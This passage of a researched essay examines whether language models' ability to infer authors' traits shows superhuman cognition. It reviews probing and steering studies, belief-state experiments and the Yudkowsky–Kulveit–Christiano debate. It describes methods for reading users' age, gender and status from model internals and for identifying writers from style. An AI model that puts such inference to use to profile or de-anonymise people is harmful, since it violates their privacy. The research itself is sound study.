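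The team also tested whether models could tell if two texts had the same author. Using a model's token probabilities was substantially more accurate than asking a model of similar size. Uluslu and colleagues found the same advantage when they inferred writers' first languages, but their models had gone through post-training. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a related method that used the pretrained Llama-3-70B. Given one sample from each of ten candidates, the method identified the writers of film reviews and blog posts about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

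These methods test whether a model can pick up a style from a sample it is given, rather than name a writer from memory as Fable 5.2 did. Picking up a style this way is closer to what the mixture formula requires, since most of the text a model learns to predict is by people it has never encountered.

### Reading traits from a network's internal activity

As a network processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A linear probe tests whether a simple weighted sum of those numbers reveals some fact, such as the writer's gender. It computes

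p = σ(θ · x)

where x is the list of numbers, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and σ is a function that turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights using texts with known answers, leaving the network itself unchanged, and then test the probe on other texts.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of LLaMa2Chat-13B. For gender, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of a conversation and gave the probe the 5,120 numbers that represent the last word in a layer. They used similar sentences for the other three traits. The best probes were right 98% of the time for age (four groups), 94% for gender (two), 96% for education (three)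 and 97% for status (three).

However, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote the conversations, following instructions such as making sure that a conversation reflected the user's gender. Models given such instructions probably exaggerate, and a probe can learn the exaggerations. When 19 real people used the system, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time after six messages. Averaged over all messages, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

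Guessing the same attributes for every participant would have beaten the probes' 78% accuracy. All 19 had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women, so describing each as a college-educated woman between 18 and 64 would have gotten at least 82% of these attributes right. The probes had no information about the group's makeup, so their lower score doesn't prove that the network contained no information about the participants. But the study gives little reason to think that the accuracy on synthetic users carries over to real ones.

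LLaMa2Chat is also a post-trained model, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what it learned from prediction alone. The age probe on Qwen in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* also used invented authors. The study's similar probes predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always giving the most common answer. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly used probes to look for grammar and meaning and much less often for social traits. No study seems to have probed a base model for the age or gender of real authors.

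### Information that a model's answers don't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's internal state, but not that the network uses it. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* makes this point, following Yonatan Belinkov, and adds that probes need baselines. The internal state has to carry a lot of information about the words in a text. If women in a collection mention their husbands more often than men do, a probe could predict gender from what the network stores about the word "husband", even if the network never connects that word with the writer's gender.

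*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a clear example and the most systematic comparison of base models with their post-trained versions. The task was to tell human writing from AI writing, so it concerns the kind of author rather than a person's traits. Laubrock gave six open base models and their final post-trained versions the same German texts with the same prompt. The score was the probability of the answer "AI" relative to "human", so a refusal or a general preference for one answer could not affect it.

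The table shows how often a randomly chosen AI text received a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. Chance is 50%. The figures are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores, averaged over the six models for the answers.

| Texts | Word-count classifier (%) | Typical probe (%) | Base models' answers (%) | Post-trained models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' chat messages and AI imitations | 89 | 83 | 43 | 37 |
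| Local newspaper articles and AI versions | at least 99 | 97 | 53 | 42 |
| Textbook summaries | at least 99 | over 99 | 60 | 50 |

The probes were very accurate in both base and post-trained models, but the models' answers were close to chance or worse. The word-count classifier, which uses no neural network, did at least as well as the probes, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models had learned anything sophisticated about authorship.

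Post-training lowered the score in 14 of 18 comparisons. On the textbook summaries, the score of the largest model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fell from 88% to 68%. For models whose developers had released intermediate versions, most of the decline came in the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. But the effect depended on the wording of the prompt: when Laubrock tried three versions, only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all of them.

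Scores below 50% mean that the models mistook signs of human writing for signs of AI. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words and many nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection used verbs more heavily. Showing the models 16 labelled examples usually improved their answers, which suggests that their errors came partly from associating the wrong clues with AI. However, the examples didn't close the gap between base and post-trained models.

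Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this information until after post-training. So post-training can either hide what a model has learned from prediction or make it available, and a small amount of data can determine which. When Laubrock added about 2,000 labelled news texts to one base model's fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became worse than chance on chat messages, where the signs of AI writing are different.

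All six models were small. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 distinguished human prose from AI prose with 94% accuracy, so post-training doesn't prevent a much stronger model from doing this task well.

### Changing the internal state

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weights to LLaMa2Chat's internal state while it wrote an answer, pushing the state towards "male" or "female", for example. They prepared 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then read pairs of answers written with opposite pushes and judged which answer went with which kind of user.

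GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 80% to 93% of the questions, depending on the trait. A second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's last message, was slightly less accurate at reading traits but raised these figures to 93–100%. The best direction for reading a trait is therefore not always the best one for changing the model's behaviour. In one example, after a push towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

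This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy that the network's representation of the user affects what it writes. It still leaves open how much the network relies on that representation in ordinary use, since the researchers' intervention may be stronger than anything a normal conversation produces. The experiment also measured changes in a chatbot's advice, but the argument about prediction depends on how much the loss changes, which Gwern's proposed test would measure.

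Laubrock used a different intervention to find where post-training had acted, copying a base model's internal state at chosen words into its post-trained version, or the reverse, and checking whether the answer changed with it. In the two models tested this way on the textbook summaries, from the middle layers onwards, copying the states at the question that followed the text transferred the change in answers, while copying the states at the words of the text did not. At that depth, the base and post-trained versions differed mainly in how they used their representation of the text to answer. In one of the two models, the representation itself also mattered in earlier layers.

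### Small networks that track a hidden source

Experiments on networks far smaller than any chatbot give the cleanest evidence that prediction alone can lead a network to represent what produced its text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on sequences from simple artificial sources. Each source has a few hidden states that determine what it produces next, and the network sees only the resulting tokens.

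One of their illustrations is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 can't be sure whether it was the fixed 1 or a random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because a random digit is a 1 only half the time. If another 1 follows, the second must be the random digit, and the observer then knows the position in the cycle for good. The general rule is

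new P(s′) = Σₛ P(s) × P(token, s′ | s) / P(token)

where s is the hidden state before the token and s′ the state after it. This is the Bayes' rule update for types of author, except that the hidden state can change with every token.

An ideal predictor has to store more than its current prediction. After a 1 and then a 0, this source is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1 next, just as it is before the observer has seen anything. But the observer now knows that the next digit isn't the random one, so seeing it will settle the position in the cycle. A network that stored only the 50–50 prediction would lose this information and make worse predictions later.

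Shai and colleagues calculated the probabilities that the ideal observer would assign to the source's hidden states after every possible sequence, and tried to recover them from a network's internal state with a linear formula. For a source with three hidden states, these probabilities form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the same pattern appeared in the network's state. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the team shuffled which probabilities went with which sequence. In a second network, the distances between internal states matched the distances between the ideal observer's probabilities closely (R² = 0.95) and the differences between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network's state therefore contained information needed only for predicting later tokens.

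These networks had no instructions, human feedback or post-training, so training on prediction must have produced the representations. The team did not test whether the networks use these representations for Bayesian updating.

Shai and colleagues suggest that the same theory applies to the different people whose writing is in a language model's training data. A model would have to work out from the text which person it is reading, as well as what that person is currently doing. They did not test this on human writing, which is far more complex than the sources they used. Those had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. In natural language, the possible beliefs would need far more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them. A trait that barely affects the loss, like the preference of 0.51 against 0.49 in the earlier example, could be among the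 first things lost.

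## Does the evidence show that prediction demands more than human understanding?

A small network trained only on prediction can learn to track the hidden source of its text. Real text comes from people describing a complicated world. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting this text well takes more intelligence than writing it. If he is right, language models' skill at inferring facts about authors could be an early sign of abilities that no author has.

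### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argued that training on human text does not limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. In his thought experiment, you are in a box, and your job is to assign probabilities to the next word of everything on the internet. Human ability is not a natural stopping point for this job, because a text can be much harder to predict than to produce.

Suppose a web page gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Anyone with a computer can write such a line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but predicting the end of the line from its beginning requires factoring the product. Similarly, a predictor of a scientific paper has to foresee results that the scientists only had to observe and write down. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example, which it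 credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors keep notes on patients with a new disease that they don't understand. A reader needs some theory of the disease, which the doctors did not have, to predict from the notes that a bat farmer with a cough will develop a fever.

Another example involves inference about the author. Someone asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Saying "mongo" takes no effort. If a mind that had read this person's entire social media history gave "mongo" a probability of 20% before hearing it, it would lose about 2.3 bits on the word, while a predictor that expected five random letters would lose about 23.5. Yudkowsky guesses that most of the work would go into figuring out exactly who is talking, which seems much harder than being that person. A predictor also has to know a writer well enough to expect mistakes that the writer only has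 to make.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. The examples of the primes and the disease would support this conclusion even if models could infer nothing about authors.

### The argument from truesight, step by step

People who use truesight as evidence for this conclusion need a fuller version of the argument introduced at the start, with five steps:

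1. Language models are better than people at inferring facts about authors.
2. They learned to do this through training by prediction.
3. They do it with a model of the person who is writing, and not with a table of cues.
4. So the prediction objective rewards modelling people beyond the human level.
5. So better predictors will need superhuman cognition.

Whether models are better than people depends on the attribute. GPT-4 beat a vote of political scientists at identifying a politician's party from one tweet, and current models very probably beat experts at identifying a writer's native language. On personality, no model clearly beat the human judges in the studies described earlier.

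The best evidence that prediction produced the skill comes from the Llama base model that guessed bloggers' gender with 80% accuracy after training only on labels it had produced itself. The highest scores come from models that have also had post-training. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, points out that such models are not simply next-token predictors, so their scores are weaker evidence about what prediction teaches.

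### A table of cues or a model of a person

The simplest way to infer an attribute is to give every cue a fixed weight and add the weights up. To choose between two types of author, a and b, this method computes

log [P(a | text) / P(b | text)] = log [P(a) / P(b)] + Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th cue in the text. Bayes' rule gives the same formula if each cue is independent of the others once we know the type of author. Word-count classifiers work in much this way, and they were about as accurate as single human readers at guessing gender and age from tweets. Nobody thinks that such a classifier understands Dutch teenagers. A language model that matches or beats one reader at these tasks therefore need not understand them either.

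Desai and colleagues found that models can identify authors very accurately even when there is no person to understand. They asked models which company's AI had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tested models' explanations included some traits that sound like character, such as Claude's dry wit, but also punctuation habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. These explanations may not be accurate, but punctuation would be a very easy clue to use.

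Defenders of the argument can reply that one language model can infer many attributes. A word-count classifier learns a single attribute from thousands of labelled examples. Without training on any of these tasks, GPT-4 inferred eight attributes of Reddit users and, in other tests, native language and political party. It also used indirect clues to the Reddit users' locations, and it was far more accurate than a word-count classifier on the politicians' tweets.

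This is good evidence that language models don't rely on a short table of words, but they could rely on an enormous one. "Hook turn" could be an entry with a very large weight for Melbourne, and a network trained on much of the internet has room for millions of entries. Language models' lead over simpler methods also varies. On arguments by ordinary users of Debate.org, GPT-4o did only slightly better than the best trained classifier.

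A table that gives each clue a fixed weight can't let one clue change what another means. Formal prose suggests an older writer, but much less so when a student is writing for a teacher. In the exam-answer study, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better after a reminder that writers adapt to their audience, so it could evidently combine the two clues but often didn't without one. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of stereotyped cues such as drinking beer or going to the mall, reports that two of the models it tested sometimes got a child user's birth year wrong and so treated the child as a teenager. This may only be bad arithmetic, but a coherent picture of a child would include a plausible year of birth.

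### Looking for the person inside the network

Chen and colleagues used probes to read a user's traits from the internal state of LLaMa2Chat, which seems to be more direct evidence of a model of the person. The probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and the team took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up information from the raw text.

Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) tested this by training classifiers only on counts of words and short character sequences in the same conversations.

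| Trait | Word and character counts (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 |
| Gender | 92 | 94 |
| Education | 97 | 96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 | 97 |

Every probe score is within the margin of error of the score for simple counts. Garg concludes that the probes neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user, because the invented users made their traits so obvious in the conversations. When the classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and then judged LLaMa2Chat's, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% on the three traits that allowed this test, because they had partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays men, women or teenagers.

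Garg proposes judging any probe by how much of the available room it fills:

(probe score − score from simple inputs) / (best possible score − score from simple inputs)

For gender, a probe could improve on the simple inputs by at most eight points, so we can learn almost nothing from the two-point difference. But other probes pass the same test easily. Othello-GPT is a small network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour when the opponent traps them between two discs. A classifier that used which player had placed each disc, but ignored the colour changes, correctly identified whose disc was on a square, or that it was empty, 81% of the time. A linear probe of the network's internal state was correct 99% of the time. The network had therefore computed the effects of the colour changes, although its input was only a list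 of moves.

So training by prediction can produce a model of something hidden, rather than just a table of cues. The Othello case also shows how easily researchers can miss such a model. The probe's accuracy fell to 74%, below the simple classifier's, when it had to label discs as black or white instead of as the current player's or the opponent's. A network might likewise represent authors in terms that don't match a researcher's categories for age or class.

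A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of text and try it on another with different cues. Garg applied this test to earlier work on probes for truth. A probe trained on statements that compare numbers told true from false Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while a classifier based on wording scored 49%. Researchers could similarly train a probe for age on dating profiles and test it on complaints to a landlord. If the probe still worked where word counts failed, that would be good evidence for something like a model of the person. No published study seems to have tried this with real authors.

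In the steering experiment by Chen and colleagues, the network's representation of its user affected the chatbot's advice. But when the researchers shifted that representation towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot denied that there are direct flights to Hawaii, which looks more like applying a stereotype than understanding someone.

Of these tasks, inferring personality is probably the closest to understanding a person in the ordinary sense, and it is also where the models' results are least impressive. Even with 200 Facebook updates to read, GPT-4 judged users' personalities only about as well as their friends did.

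### How much of the advantage is memory

Some of the most impressive results, such as naming the ICML reviewers, depend heavily on the text the model was trained on. Memory of that text also seems to explain much of the models' lead over people at next-token prediction.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people with language models at guessing the next token in passages from web pages. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every person. Practice did not seem to help much, since seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored only 26–32%.

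The game was a little unfair to people because tokens are often odd fragments of words. When the team counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. The team also asked people which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and used their answers to estimate a human perplexity. It was worse than the smallest GPT-2's, but this method penalises people for being bad at stating probabilities, which is a separate skill from predicting text.

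Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that predicting web text sometimes requires broader knowledge than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also mentions stored knowledge as a possible reason that models predict tokens better than people, and adds that a model could do so and still plan poorly.

Oh and Linzen (2025) present more direct evidence about memory in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. People read a word more slowly when they did not expect it, so a model that predicts text as people do should assign low probability to the words that slow readers down. Among early language models, those that predicted text better also matched human reading times more closely. From about 2022, studies of stronger models found that better prediction meant a worse match.

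Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, and the model retains much more of its text. It also has near-perfect access to earlier words in the current text, so it can predict a name that last appeared many pages ago. Several findings fit this explanation. The models predict proper names much better than people do. Models trained on less text match human reading times better, and most studies that limited a model's access to earlier words also found a closer match.

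Some of this supports Yudkowsky's expectation that strong predictors won't process text as people do. Most readers of "The old man the boat" take "man" for a noun and have to start again, while language models predict only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep several readings open at once. But a better memory for names and words is different from a deeper understanding of the people who write.

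One reply is that prediction also rewards breadth of knowledge. The log loss is the same whether a prediction comes from a clever inference or a remembered fact, and inference usually needs facts, as the hook-turn comment shows. This is right, so we shouldn't dismiss a model's knowledge of thousands of writers as a trick. But it supports only the claim that prediction rewards knowing about more people, while the five steps are meant to show that it rewards understanding them better.

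The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky, describing GPT-4 as superhuman in width. GPT-4 has to model the writing of all humanity, a task that doesn't suit a single human mind. Kulveit expects that if every person on Earth studied one other person and read everything that person had written, humanity as a whole would do significantly better than GPT-4. Nobody has tested this, even on a small scale, although researchers could compare a model with a hundred people who each predict one friend's writing.

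### What the objective rewards beyond the human level

The prediction objective can reward better inference about authors whether the model uses cues, memory or a rich picture of the writer. It rewards inference beyond the human level as long as a text contains more evidence about its author than human readers use. Tests of gender, native language and political party show that texts often contain such evidence. In the Dutch Twitter study, even a simple classifier based on word counts was right about some of the people whom most players misjudged.

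A small calculation shows that nothing special happens to the reward at the human level. Suppose that at some point in a text, 60% of men and 40% of women would choose the first of two wordings, and that the author is equally likely to be a man or a woman. A predictor that knows nothing about the author loses 1 bit there. Now take predictors that guess the author's gender with varying accuracy and give each guess exactly the confidence it deserves:

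| How often the gender guess is right | Bits saved at this choice |
|---|---|
| 75.7% (single human raters on 20 tweets) | 0.008 |
| 90.2% (GPT-4 on 100 tweets) | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.029 |

Improving from the human raters' accuracy to GPT-4's reduces prediction loss slightly more than reaching the human level did. These reductions are tiny, but they add up over long texts and a whole training collection. The objective stops rewarding a better understanding of the author only when the predictor has used all the evidence in the text, because the best a predictor can do is be exactly as uncertain as that evidence warrants.

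In a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter took its argument to be roughly that the objective keeps rewarding higher ability after a model reaches the human level. Yudkowsky confirmed a closely related reading, that the training task is harder than matching human ability, as is true of practically every task. In this modest form, the claim is correct. It also doesn't depend on whether language models have a model of the person, so the fourth step holds even if the third fails, provided that "modelling people" means only predicting their attributes and words.

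### Why a hard task doesn't make a capable model

Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit agrees that human text doesn't cap a model's ability but rejects this argument for that conclusion. Human brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input. Perfectly predicting the signals that reach a human retina would be about as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, since either would require understanding nearly everything. One of Kulveit's friends analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, so a human brain may even have to predict particle physics.

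On this view, it makes no sense to compare doing one task perfectly with a person doing another imperfectly. The comparison has to specify how well each task must be done. A person could not predict web text as well as GPT-4, which in turn could not do everything a person does at the human level, so neither fact shows that one is more capable overall.

Kulveit thinks it is more useful to ask how a limited system divides its effort. Trying to predict every mistake a person makes would often waste that effort. If a writer mistypes one word in a hundred at random, even a perfect predictor loses 0.08 bits per word because the timing of the typos is unpredictable. Systematic mistakes are predictable, but the most efficient way to predict them may be to copy the process that causes them, which would make the predictor partly an imitator after all.

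Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to refute the idea that a model trained to imitate human text can't learn abilities that humans lack. His point was that being human isn't enough to do the models' task well. Kulveit agreed with that point but still held that the sentence about mathematical truth was a bad argument for it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also agreed with much of the post. Christiano expects predictors to think very differently from humans and, in the limit, to become much smarter. But Christiano argues that an unreachable perfect score reveals little about a model that is nowhere near it. Christiano's example is rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, which in some sense makes this game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem.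 But a program that wins a third of the time has learned nothing about codebreaking, because random play does equally well.

Yudkowsky's example of a text that gives the product of two primes, then the primes themselves, shows a similar gap between what the training objective rewards and what models learn. If the product has 2,048 binary digits, a predictor that could factor it would save roughly 1,000 bits on the first prime alone. Knowing exactly which of eight billion people wrote a text would save an ideal predictor at most 33 bits. Yet language models learn to recognise authors, while Yudkowsky accepts that they won't learn to factor numbers of this size.

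A likely reason is that training proceeds by small adjustments, each of which has to lower the loss. Learning one more habit of Australian writers immediately makes a model slightly better at predicting their text, but learning half of a factoring method doesn't help it predict any of the digits, so training doesn't reinforce the partial method. How much a skill would lower the loss once learned is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn it. Models' success at inferring facts about authors suggests that they will keep improving at tasks where partial knowledge helps, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where it doesn't.

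### The job and the mechanism

Christiano also asks where a model's most useful thinking comes from. A model might predict the outcome of a news story directly, from its knowledge of similar stories. Or it might predict how a person would reason about the story and follow those steps to an answer. If the second way works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning rather than from a superhuman method of its own.

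The evidence from experiments on authors is mixed. Uluslu and colleagues found that a model's token probabilities were better evidence of a writer's native language than its direct answers. But Fable 5.2 named more little-known Reddit users when it reasoned for longer, which is closer to how a human investigator would work.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a related distinction between the task that shaped a system and the mechanism the task produced. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Brains also learn by predicting sensory input, but adding three and three doesn't feel like prediction. In the same way, next-token prediction shaped a language model's network without determining what happens inside it.

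Alexander's example is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line by representing the character count on a helix in a six-dimensional space. It compares the count with other quantities by rotating such curves. Someone who knew only the training task would not have guessed this. Alexander suggests that six dimensions are a compromise, because a separate feature for every position would use up too many dimensions and a single number would be too imprecise.

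Alexander argues convincingly against people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors. But his argument also weakens the inference from truesight to superhuman cognition. If the task doesn't determine the mechanism, a model trained on a task that rewards superhuman inference about authors might make those inferences without understanding people. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out, and so far they have looked mostly at small models and artificial conversations.

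### One superhuman skill and general ability

The guessing game provides a counterexample to the last step of the argument, from better predictors to superhuman cognition. The small early models were already better than people at next-token prediction, yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probability of all the plausible ones, using any detail that affects them. So a system can be superhuman at its training task and well below humans at most others. Kulveit makes the same point with a phone, which can store a random 50,000-digit number that no person could remember.

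A defender can reply that early models gained their lead from the easy parts of the task, such as grammar, common phrases and famous names. Once a model has learned these, it can lower its loss further only by learning harder things, which may eventually require general reasoning. In the example of the doctors' notes, a weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but a very accurate one has to learn how the disease develops.

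Some evidence fits this reply. Desai and colleagues also tested how well models could tell whether a person or an AI had supplied the wording and the ideas of a text. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with an index of general capability, so this skill seems to improve as models become more capable overall. But the correlation can't show that better judgments about authors required better general reasoning, or the reverse, because the models came out over more than two years in which developers improved nearly every ability.

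A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised another objection, summarising an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The commenter wrote that even extremely good prediction of human text doesn't imply an ability to produce long stretches of it, because each generated word takes the model slightly further from the text it learned to predict, and its mistakes accumulate. Others replied that a model can notice and correct its mistakes, as people do. Progress since then has supported their view. By mid-2026, AGI Friday judged that a week's access to Claude Fable 5 would get more software work done than a full-time junior developer.

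That progress doesn't confirm the argument from prediction either, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. As early as 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question of what such training could achieve by itself "academic", since companies were already adding synthetic data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. AGI Friday concludes only that there is no clear ceiling on how smart a predictor could become. If a model like Fable 5.2 shows superhuman reasoning, it may have learned this from rewards for solving problems, and predicting what people write may never have required it.
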